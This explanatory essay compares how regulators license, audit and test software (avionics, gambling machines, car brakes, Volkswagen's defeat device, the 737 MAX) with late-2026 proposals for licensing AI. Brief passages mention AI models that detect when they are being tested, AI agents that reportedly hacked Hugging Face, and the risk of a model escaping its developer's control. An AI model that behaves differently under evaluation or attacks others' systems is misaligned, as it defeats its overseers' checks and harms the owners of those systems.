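# Licensing, Auditing and Compliance Testing of AI, and Their Dependence on Human Experts Who Can Verify Code

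## How licensing, auditing and compliance testing work

Licensing, auditing and compliance testing are ways to control products and activities that can hurt people who are unable to check them themselves. Airline passengers cannot inspect the engine, for example, nor can parents test a vaccine. Under licensing, a government forbids something until a qualified person has examined it. In an audit, the government sends outsiders to examine what a company claims. In compliance testing, it has a laboratory measure the product against a fixed limit. Most dangerous industries are subject to some mixture of these. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for both licensing and independent audits of artificial intelligence, and senators from both parties proposed licensing schemes the same year.

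Software suits these methods because its source code, the instructions that programmers write, sets out what the machine will do in each situation, and a trained person can read it. Regulators of aircraft and gambling machines have relied on this for decades, but only part of an AI system can be read this way.

### Permission, examination, measurement

A licence is revocable permission, granted in advance, for an activity or product that would otherwise be unlawful. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues on proposals for American AI law, contrasts licensing with registration. An applicant for registration files some details, which inform the government that the activity exists, whereas a licensor has to review the case and deliberate before approving it. American pesticide "registration" is in effect licensing, despite its name, because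 it depends on a detailed weighing of costs and benefits.

A licence can cover a person, a firm or a product. Doctors get theirs after passing examinations. A nuclear reactor operator's licence covers the firm and what it may do on a site. To license a vaccine, the manufacturer sends the US Food and Drug Administration its laboratory and clinical studies and a draft label, and sometimes opens the factory to inspectors. Some proposals for AI would license the company, some the model, and a few the engineer.

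An audit is an examination, by someone other than the maker, of whether claims are true or rules were followed, though the word is also used for internal checks, known as first-party audits. A customer who examines a supplier conducts a second-party audit, while a third-party audit requires an examiner with no stake on either side. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, an outside consultant who runs a company's internal audit on its behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. Guha and colleagues borrow a stricter test from accounting, where an auditor counts as independent only if the audit fee is the only money it takes from the client. They also note an even stricter test, under which the client pays nothing, as with a public inspectorate.

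A compliance test measures a product against a fixed standard and ends in a pass or fail. Its value depends on the standard. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) use a water pipe to illustrate two kinds of standard. A performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and leaves the maker free to choose the material, while a design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for invention. They also warn that testing may not cover the whole product. For example, a coffee pot can meet every requirement for its electrical cord even though nobody has examined the heating element.

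| | Licence | Audit | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the activity starts, with renewal or revocation later | At intervals or after an incident, mostly while the firm is operating | Before sale, then on samples from the factory or the shops |
| Object | A person, a firm, a product or an activity | Usually a firm and its processes, sometimes a product or a single claim | A product |
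| Sanction | Refusal, suspension or revocation, after which carrying on is an offence | An adverse report, on which regulators, customers, insurers or courts may act | No approval or safety mark, and a recall if the product is already on sale |

Real regimes nest these tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in European CE marking, the system behind the two letters on most electrical goods. The manufacturer tests the product against agreed standards, declares that it complies, keeps the technical file and accepts legal responsibility. For riskier products, an accredited outside firm (a "notified body") must also review the design and run tests. Public authorities then spot-check goods on the market and can order recalls or fines.

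### From a rule to a sanction

Licensing, auditing and compliance testing all follow the same steps. They start with a rule, usually in general words. For example, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), which covers passenger-car brakes, requires the brakes to halt the car "safely, speedily and effectively". Because nobody can measure that directly, the regulation also sets a standard, a maximum stopping distance from a stated speed. The standard determines what evidence the manufacturer has to produce, which may be a test report, an inspection report or an audit report. An expert judges whether the evidence shows that the product meets the standard, and an authority then grants, refuses or withdraws approval based on that judgment.

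Carnahan and Phelps add two further elements, surveillance and accreditation. Surveillance means repeating part of the examination from time to time so that the approval remains meaningful. In accreditation, a separate body examines the competence of the laboratories, inspectors and certifiers. Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the relevant standard, though in many places staff from similar bodies also assess them, so the hierarchy ultimately rests only on the reputation of people who know the subject.

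Testing and inspection also depend on expertise, but to different degrees. A technician can run a stopping test by following a procedure. The international definition of inspection allows an inspector to use "professional judgement" to decide whether something meets a general requirement. The outcome depends more on the inspector when the standard is vaguer, and Carnahan and Phelps concede that using professional judgement makes the result more subjective.

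Experts need a standard to judge whether a system complies with a rule. New York City ordered bias audits of hiring software, then twice delayed enforcement while firms asked what exactly they had to measure, according to Guha and colleagues. Standards also take a long time to develop and put into use. American agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and NIST published a standard on fingerprint ridges in 1986. Ten-finger collection at all US airports and visa offices did not begin until 2008.

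### A braking controller of 10,000 lines

Suppose a car maker has written a new braking controller, about 10,000 lines of code. It reads the pedal position and the speed of each wheel, and sets the pressure at each brake. A separate emergency-braking function can override it. This is a small program. NHTSA's *Request for Comment on Automotive Electronic Control Systems Safety and Security*, a notice from the American road-safety regulator, put the typical car of 2009 at 100 million lines, ten thousand times as many. One competent engineer could read the whole controller in weeks.

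The test laboratory wants a car. Under the UN regulation its staff load the car to its maximum mass, bring the brakes to between 65 and 100 °C, find a level road with good grip and drive at 100 km/h with the engine disconnected. The driver then presses the pedal with a force of no more than 500 newtons. The stopping distance *s*, in metres, must satisfy

*s* ≤ 0.1*v* + 0.0060*v*²

where *v* is the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h that gives 10 + 60 = 70 metres. The formula has a simple physical reading. A car covers 0.1*v* metres in 0.36 seconds, so that much of the allowance is for the brakes to take hold. The remaining 0.0060*v*² is the distance the car needs if it then slows at a steady 6.43 metres per second squared, which is also the minimum average deceleration in the regulation. The car must stay within a lane 3.5 metres wide, and the wheels must not lock above 15 km/h. Then the staff repeat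 the exercise with the car empty. Nobody on the track needs to know that the car contains any software at all.

The licensing body, in this example the national type-approval authority, has to consider what happens when something breaks. In countries that require type approval, a manufacturer needs it before selling a car model. UNECE prescribes a file of documents for electronic systems that other systems can override. The manufacturer lists every input and output with its working range, outlines the software architecture and identifies the design methods and tools. It explains whether the controller responds to a failed part by continuing with reduced function, switching to a backup, or dropping the higher-level feature and warning the driver. It must also keep an analysis of how the system behaves under each relevant fault and make it available for inspection. The authority can then have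 engineers feed false signals into individual units to check whether the car's behaviour matches the analysis.

None of this requires anyone outside the company to read the code. The manufacturer need only "be prepared, if required, to show some evidence" of how its programmers arrived at the logic. The company's own staff read the code closely, and the outside expert looks for signs that they did it well. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed tightening this part of the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, the proposal would have the testing body inspect the safety approach itself, along with the manufacturer's validation plans and results.

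An auditor would examine the company's records to check who reviewed the code, whether the reviewers had also written it, what happened to the defects they found, and whether the software installed in cars at the factory matches the version on file. The auditor would judge these records against a standard for the development process. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), the software part of the industry's functional-safety standard, covers development from safety requirements through architecture, the design and testing of individual units, and integration, to a final verification that the software meets those requirements.

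Licensing, auditing and compliance testing all rely on someone who can read the program. Suppose that person is checking a brake controller against its specification, the precise statement of what the program must and must not do. One requirement is that if a wheel-speed signal disappears for more than 20 milliseconds, the controller must stop adjusting that wheel's brake and light the warning lamp.

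The reader first traces the requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. She also checks that each block of code matches a requirement, since a block that matches none is either unnecessary or something nobody has thought about. She then inspects the lines and finds that the programmer's timer counts program cycles, each five milliseconds long, instead of milliseconds. The controller therefore waits 100 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels nearly three metres. The stopping test could not reveal this delay, because the sensors work throughout the test. A laboratory that cut the sensor wire would see the lamp come on, but might well not notice that it came on late.

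She then checks whether any of the company's own tests exercise these lines, since a test suite can pass without ever removing a sensor signal. Last, she records an identifier and a digital fingerprint of the finished program, so that anyone can later compare the approved version with the software in the cars. The regulation depends on this step. The manufacturer must update the software's identification whenever a change alters its function under the regulation, and must notify the authority of every modification to the braking system. The authority then either accepts that the modification is unlikely to do appreciable harm or orders a further report from the testing body. It normally checks production every two years and may withdraw the approval if the cars no longer match the approved type.

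### What there is to read in an AI system

A modern AI system, such as an agent that handles a company's customer accounts, also has source code, which includes the program that trained the model and the program that runs it. Programmers or, increasingly, AI systems write this code, and a trained person can read it. But the code determines little about how the system behaves. The program that runs the model mostly multiplies and adds, and the same program can run a model that refuses to help plan a burglary or one that agrees to.

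Those two models differ in their weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that largely determine its behaviour. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. They have no names or comments, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Researchers can use experiments to work out some of what happens inside a network, but nobody can go through the weights the way the engineer went through the controller.

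The scaffold, which some papers call the harness, is the ordinary code, prompts and tools around the model that turn it into a working agent. A person can read all of it, but reading it doesn't always show what the agent will do. Suppose the company wants its agent never to delete a customer's records without asking. If it writes that instruction into the prompt, a reader can find the sentence in a minute but can't tell whether the model will obey it, because that depends on the weights. If the company instead writes a few lines of code that block the delete command until a human clicks a button, she can check that safeguard much as she checked the warning lamp, including whether the agent has some other route to the records. So how much of an AI system's safety a reader can verify depends partly on whether its developers enforce safeguards in code or rely on the model to follow instructions.

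Outside evaluators with black-box access see only a system's inputs and outputs, while those with white-box access also see the weights, the code and the training records. Brundage and colleagues describe a grey zone in between, in which evaluators see, for instance, samples of internal logs or the model's intermediate reasoning. They report that most third-party evaluations are still black-box. They list many things a developer could open up to evaluators, including system prompts, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, records of computing power, board minutes and interviews with staff.

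White-box access to the braking controller comes close to understanding it, since whoever has the code can work out what it does. An auditor with an AI model's weights can't work out what the model does by reading them, but can run valuable experiments that an outsider can't, such as retraining the model slightly or watching its internal activity as it answers.

### Three conditions

The braking example goes smoothly because it meets three conditions that the tools rely on. The first is that the thing being examined is legible, meaning that a qualified person can work out from it what it will do. In an AI system, the source code and the ordinary code in the scaffold meet this condition, but the weights do not.

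It also stays the same after approval, or changes only in ways that the authority is told about. AI developers constantly revise their models, the software around them and the instructions they run on, and Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Guha and colleagues ask how substantial an update must be before the developer has to apply for a license again. The Food and Drug Administration has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe certain future changes in the original application, so that one approval covers them. The Stanford essay expresses doubt that this would work for general-purpose models.

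Licensing, auditing and compliance testing also require competent reviewers who are independent of the maker. Guha and colleagues doubted that the US government could hire and keep enough technical staff, and wrote that no agency was well placed to audit AI. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged a shortage of qualified auditors, but cited the growth of product-testing laboratories as evidence that strong enough demand eventually produces them.

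People who disagree about how to regulate AI mostly disagree about which of these conditions still hold, which could be restored and what that would take, and what could replace a human reader where the conditions fail.

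## How regulators have checked software until now

In civil aviation, the person who reads the code usually works for the company that wrote it. Government engineers read only samples, and they delegate much of that work to the manufacturer's staff. Gambling regulators rely more on outside laboratories, which ask for a machine's complete source code before they approve the machine. Emissions regulators measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's diesel cars but did not examine the code.

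### Aircraft software under DO-178C

Most makers of aircraft software follow the DO-178C standard. RTCA, an American standards body, issued the first version in 1982 and the current one in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to show that software meets its safety rules. Manufacturers may propose another way, but if they choose DO-178C, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) requires them to satisfy every objective that applies to their software.

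The number of objectives software must meet rises with the harm it could do. Engineers work out the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, then assign the software one of five levels. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, the effects range from a catastrophe that could destroy the aircraft to no effect on safety.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
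|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage requirement |
| E | None | Nothing: DO-178C sets no objectives |

The manufacturer then builds the software in layers, from system requirements to software requirements, a design, source code and finally object code, which the computer runs. Engineers record which item in each layer corresponds to which item in the layer above, and which test checks it. Reviewers inside the company check the results, including the source code, often with a checklist. AdaCore's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews* quotes the standard's description of such a review as "a qualitative assessment of correctness", which also describes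 what the engineer did with the braking controller. For some objectives, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. According to the encyclopedia entry *DAL A*, an automated tool can sometimes replace that reviewer, but the manufacturer must then show that the tool is fit for the job.

As an example of the coverage rules in the table, suppose a program moves the tailplane if the nose is too high *and* the flaps are up *and* the autopilot is off. One test in which all three conditions are true will run every statement. A second, in which all three are false, makes the decision false, so both outcomes have been tested. The program would still pass both tests if the programmer had typed "or" in place of the last "and". Level A therefore adds what LDRA's *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis* calls modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition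 can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. The test with the autopilot on exposes the mistake, because the tailplane moves when it should stay still. A decision with ten conditions joined this way would need eleven tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

Coverage also helps to find code that no requirement calls for. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, without looking at the code. If some lines never run during the tests, either a requirement lacks a test or the lines don't implement any requirement, and a person has to read them to find out which. An FAA research report gives both purposes for coverage analysis, to measure how complete the tests are and to help show that the program contains no unintended function.

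### Who does the checking for the government

The FAA reviews only part of this work. Under its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), sampling is "the primary means" of assessing compliance. Reviewers might trace a few requirements through the source code to the test results, and judge the rest of the project from those. They may also interview programmers or watch a test. The number of reviews depends on factors such as the software's level, its novelty and the applicant's experience, and the guidelines allow for none.

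The process used to be more prescriptive. The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) described four reviews: one of the plans, one when at least half of the requirements, design and code was ready, one when at least half of the test data was ready, and one of the finished product. In April 2017, a revision of the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* deleted part of the chapter on these reviews "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews".

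American law lets the FAA delegate examination and testing to qualified private people. These designees, many of whom work for the manufacturer, may carry out reviews on paper and on site, and an authorised engineer can sign the form that approves a version of the software for official testing. Most aviation authorities delegate similarly because it gives them access to expertise they lack. It also means that the person making a judgment for the government may depend on the applicant for a salary.

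Before an official test, inspectors check that the right program is on board. They confirm that the files came from the manufacturer's controlled library, that staff followed the approved instructions for building and loading them, and that the version numbers and integrity checks match. The source code is part of the approved design, except at the less critical levels. A manufacturer that wants to modify approved software must analyse how far the change reaches and repeat any verification it affects.

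### Gambling machines and their fingerprints

Code review for gambling machines is narrower than for aircraft, and in some ways stricter. The program is smaller, and the main requirement is simply that chance alone must decide the outcome of a game of chance.

In Ontario, someone who had no direct part in developing a new gaming device control program must review its source code. Under *Gaming Device Control Programs*, the rules of the provincial regulator, AGCO, the reviewer must trace the code from the call to the random number generator to the point where it determines the result, and confirm that no other routine can alter or bypass the number. The reviewer must also account for every other use of the generator and look for code that could interfere with the game, such as a cheat or an "Easter egg". Either an accredited laboratory or a person authorised by the supplier can do this work,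 so the reviewer may be an employee of the supplier.

Statistical tests can't replace this reading. Ontario requires the generator's outputs to be independent, evenly distributed and unpredictable, and a laboratory can check that with a large enough sample. But if a routine paid a jackpot after a particular sequence of button presses, millions of ordinary games would still look random. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private testing company, combines source-code review, statistical analysis and verification of the software when it analyzes a random number generator (*Composite Submission Requirements*, 2016). For a new submission, GLI asks for the complete source code, the compiled files and instructions for changing the values in memory that control winning combinations (*Submit New Software*), which would let testers force rare results instead of waiting for them. GLI also writes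 standards, and says many jurisdictions start from them when drafting their own rules.

Regulators use a digital fingerprint, like the one in the braking example, to detect whether a casino has swapped the program after approval. GLI's *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023) calls this fingerprint a signature. The laboratory calculates it from the compiled program, and an inspector can repeat the calculation on the casino floor. The check matters even where nobody is cheating, because a single submission may go through two, three or more versions, according to NIGC's guide for inspectors of tribal casinos, *IT-112 System Verification and Authentication Participant Guide* (2018). Under *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* in the Missouri Code of State Regulations, newer machines must have a port through which an agent can run the check without removing the circuit board.

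Signatures vary in strength. NIGC's *System Verification* (2017) lists methods from CRC-16 to SHA-512. CRC-16 has only 65,536 possible values and was designed to catch accidental corruption, so a competent cheater can adjust an altered program until its value matches the original's. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-512.

A matching signature shows that the program is the one the laboratory approved, but not that the laboratory reviewed it well. When the signature changes, a person has to decide how much the change matters. Ontario's regulator decides case by case and may order a new source-code review. A signature can be calculated for any file, including the weights of an AI model, so regulators could confirm which model a company is running far more easily than they could review it.

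### Volkswagen's defeat device

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen. Software in the company's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the four-cylinder cars in the notice were from model years 2009 to 2015, so the deception lasted through seven model years of testing.

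The laboratories measured emissions correctly, but the software could recognise the test by its fixed procedure. The procedure is fixed so that every manufacturer takes the same test and any laboratory can repeat the result. The stopping test for car brakes would be about as easy to recognise, because it uses a set speed, a level road and a disconnected engine. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

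Measuring exhaust from cars in use exposed the cheating. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, tested diesel cars this way. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that they found raised emissions in both older and newer designs of exhaust treatment. They hadn't been looking for cheating. In Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Drew Kodjak, the council's director, explains that they had been finding high emissions from cars in Europe and suspected that European tests were weaker than American ones.

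The program had to contain code that checked whether a test was under way, but someone reading it might not have recognised that code. Engine software is much larger than a slot machine's, and a company that sets out to deceive its regulator can disguise the code or write an innocent-looking requirement to explain it. The tracing in DO-178C gives only limited protection against this, because it works best for a manufacturer that wants to find its own mistakes.

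The EPA responded within days by telling manufacturers that it would add tests designed to look for defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). This was a reasonable choice, because researchers had exposed the discrepancy without seeing the code. The old system was weak because the manufacturer could predict the test and no outsider read the code as a backup.

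### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX went through a much fuller examination, with safety analyses and reviewers at many stages. Boeing applied for certification in June 2012, and the FAA granted it in March 2017. Two of the planes then crashed after takeoff, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

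In both 737 MAX crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. The MAX's engines differed in size and position from those on earlier 737s, and Boeing added MCAS to make the plane handle like the earlier models, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS took its data from a single sensor, which measures the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, although every MAX carried two such sensors. The sensor it used failed on both flights. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) describes relying on one sensor as contrary to an FAA requirement and to long-standing engineering principles.

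Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. During flight testing, it found that the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The most detailed account of this change is *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel wrote that a "relatively benign system" had become "a much more aggressive system".

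Boeing did not consistently update its safety and hazard assessments to match the new design, and the panel found that nobody had identified how the changes might affect the crew's workload. A description of MCAS was also removed from the draft operating manual for pilots, so the FAA board responsible for assessing pilots' training needs was only partly aware of the function.

Accounts of what the FAA knew differ in emphasis. Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, a law review article that draws on press investigations, writes that Boeing's management failed to disclose the late expansion of MCAS to the FAA or to pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accuses Boeing of concealing information. The joint panel is more cautious. It found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that information reached separate groups in fragments, which made it hard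 for anyone to see what the whole system could do. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* notes that the description Boeing submitted lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how far it could push the nose down. The majority party's staff wrote the committee's main report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and the FAA set up the joint panel, so either account may be slanted, but both agree that the FAA did not understand the system it was approving.

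Delegation made this worse. The FAA had handed a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing's own authorised staff. The panel thought that the FAA office supervising them was short of specialists, and found that some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft. It also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. According to Business Jet Traveler's summary of the House report, Boeing employees with this authority failed in several cases to pass on information that could have improved safety. The panel argued that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the authority stays closely enough involved, which the FAA had not done.

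MCAS moved the stabilizer, the large surface at the tail, to change how the control column felt to the pilot, a use the regulations had never accounted for. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required a special analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the smaller surface that the pilot moves with the column.

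More code reading alone would probably not have saved the aircraft. The design called for one sensor, so code that read one sensor did what its specification required. Somebody had to question the specification, including Boeing's assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would travel about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. Yet one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, according to Business Jet Traveler, and Boeing did not tell the FAA. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know what is about to go wrong, and the panel found no studies that supported it.

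The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new flight-control software before the aircraft could return to service. The safety issues the FAA (2022) lists include MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its ability to reset and repeat its command, and the extent of its authority over the stabilizer. The rules on modified products, which allowed Boeing to certify the MAX as a variant of an aircraft first approved in 1967, were a wider problem. The panel found that the FAA had followed these rules, but that they did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes.

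### What the safety record supports

Even so, certified aircraft are extremely safe. The joint panel reported a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and one passenger death on American airlines in more than ten years. It credited much of this record to the FAA's certification process. The 737 MAX crashes don't negate that record, and critics of aviation's methods have to explain how a process with such obvious conflicts of interest produced it.

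It is harder to know how much of the credit for this safety record belongs to people who read code, because airliners also have backup systems, trained crews and regular maintenance, and investigators study each accident and pass on what they learn. DO-178C lists objectives without fully explaining why meeting them should make software safe. A NASA team working for the FAA had to reconstruct that argument objective by objective in a January 2018 report. The record is therefore good evidence for all these safeguards taken together, but weaker evidence for any one of them. The joint panel also warned that as systems grow more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, complying with every applicable rule may not make an aircraft safe.

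The package also depends on people being able to read the software, and they can't read AI weights that way. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, cite aviation as one of the successes of expert-agency oversight and want to keep parts of that approach for AI. But they argue that nobody can directly analyse a deep-learning system or audit it against regulations.

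## Licensing by an expert agency, and the case against it

Judge and colleagues want to gather authority over AI in one expert agency, even if nobody can audit a deep-learning system against regulations. The agency would issue licences, demand disclosures about training data and models, and intervene quickly when something went wrong. They want governments to contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into provably safe designs. They also want formal verification, which is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system's behaviour meets its specification.

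AI companies were asking for licences well before the current bills. In May 2023, Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. Guha and colleagues cite both his call and one from Microsoft, which wanted rules like those requiring banks to guard against fraud and terrorism. The same year, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked Congress for something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh risks against benefits before large-scale deployment.

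Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that this comparison works, but they explain well why a licence can change what companies do. A drug regulator can veto a product and usually sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm runs more tests and runs them the way the regulator wants. The firm also has a reason to behave well for years, since most of its profit comes from new drugs, each of which will need approval. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision, so much of a veto's effect comes before the regulator uses it. AI developers also depend on their newest products for income and would feel similar pressure.

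### What a government could license

An AI licence could cover the company, the training run, the finished model or a particular use of it, and an examiner would need different evidence for each. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, one of the more specific proposals, would turn the national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue separate licences for training, computing power and applications. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, points out that 28 governments agreed in 2023 to intervene in dangerous AI development, but that the companies' own commitments are still voluntary.

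Licensing a company resembles licensing the operator of a nuclear reactor. The examiner would check whether the weights could be stolen, who can order a shutdown and whether that person depends on the sales department, and whether the company records its tests and reports bad results. An experienced auditor could do most of this without understanding neural networks in depth. But the licence would be little evidence that any particular model is safe, because a well-run company can still train a dangerous one.

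ControlAI would require a licence for any training run above 10^25 operations. Applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that turned out to be unacceptable. The examiner could judge these plans and check the amount of computing power, but could not examine the model's behaviour, because the model would not exist yet. To make unlicensed runs harder to hide, ControlAI would also license data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second and require them to identify their customers. A data centre running continuously at exactly that speed would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. The rule would therefore cover many sites too slow to complete such a run alone in a useful time, which would make it harder to split a run among them.

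Carpenter and Ezell argue that an unreleased AI model is riskier to keep than a drug that has failed its trials. The drug usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody, but someone could steal the model's weights. A government that examined models only on the day of release could therefore already be too late.

Licensing the finished model is what most people mean by an FDA for AI, and it is the hardest form of licensing to carry out. The examiner has to judge whether the model will help someone build a weapon, or escape its developer's control, in untested situations. ControlAI would forbid any system that lacks a "safety case", a robust argument for why the AI won't use the dangerous capabilities in question. A safety case for the braking controller could cite the lines of code that carry out each requirement, but one for a neural network has to rely mainly on test results, experiments on the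 network's internal activity, and safeguards outside the model.

Licensing a use gives a code reader more to do. For the agent that handles customer accounts, an examiner could check the block on the delete command and compare the remaining risks with the harm a wrong deletion would cause. ControlAI's application licence would cover developers who build on an approved model, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability, though somebody would have to decide what counts as significant. There could be a vast number of applications, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the companies deploying a model often have less expertise than its developer and can't see the information they need to test it properly.

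### The proposals of late 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, which would permanently ban superintelligence and license advanced AI below that level. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would first pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that each model would need separate approval before deployment, and that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission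 to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that laboratories would have to give the department access to all their digital and physical infrastructure, and that the department could adjust the threshold as the technology advanced. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Before any licensing began, an examiner applying the ban would have to decide how broad that range must be and whether some existing models already qualify.

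Representative Pramila Jayapal released a different scheme on 1 October, the National AI Charter Act, a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a ten-year charter, with executives certifying compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release. A new authority would charter the smaller companies, but Congress itself would approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. Politicians would therefore decide on every leading developer, whereas Judge and colleagues propose an expert agency. The framework doesn't define "AI company".

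Some bills borrow parts of licensing. According to the text on congress.wiki, S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would run the programme, which Congress Docket describes as including classified tests and attempts to break the system's safeguards. Developers would have to take part in the programme, which is a weaker requirement than having to pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, the government would license the independent organisations that assess developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

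Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated its own draft in October. Developers would have to test their most powerful models and submit to registered outside evaluators, but they would not need permission to release a model. According to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic has a stake in how hard this is to prove. In June 2026 the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US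 lawmakers* reports.

None of these is law. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but their AI agenda is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress sits in January will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them under a president who has resisted federal oversight of AI.

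### The wrong target, or no target at all

Guha and colleagues compare the alarm over AI to an earlier panic. In 2010, after a company announced the first life form "out of a computer", Congress held a hearing and commentators feared that amateurs would soon be making pathogens at home. The doomsday scenarios did not come true. Guha and colleagues also dispute one of the main pieces of evidence in the AI debate, an MIT exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and named DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They call licensing a regulatory mismatch here, because if chatbots add so little, licensing them does little about pandemics, and the government might do better to control the laboratories and the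 suppliers of materials.

The objection was strong against the models of 2023, but it applies less well to harms an AI system causes through its own actions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. A library could not have done this, and there is no supplier further down the chain to regulate instead.

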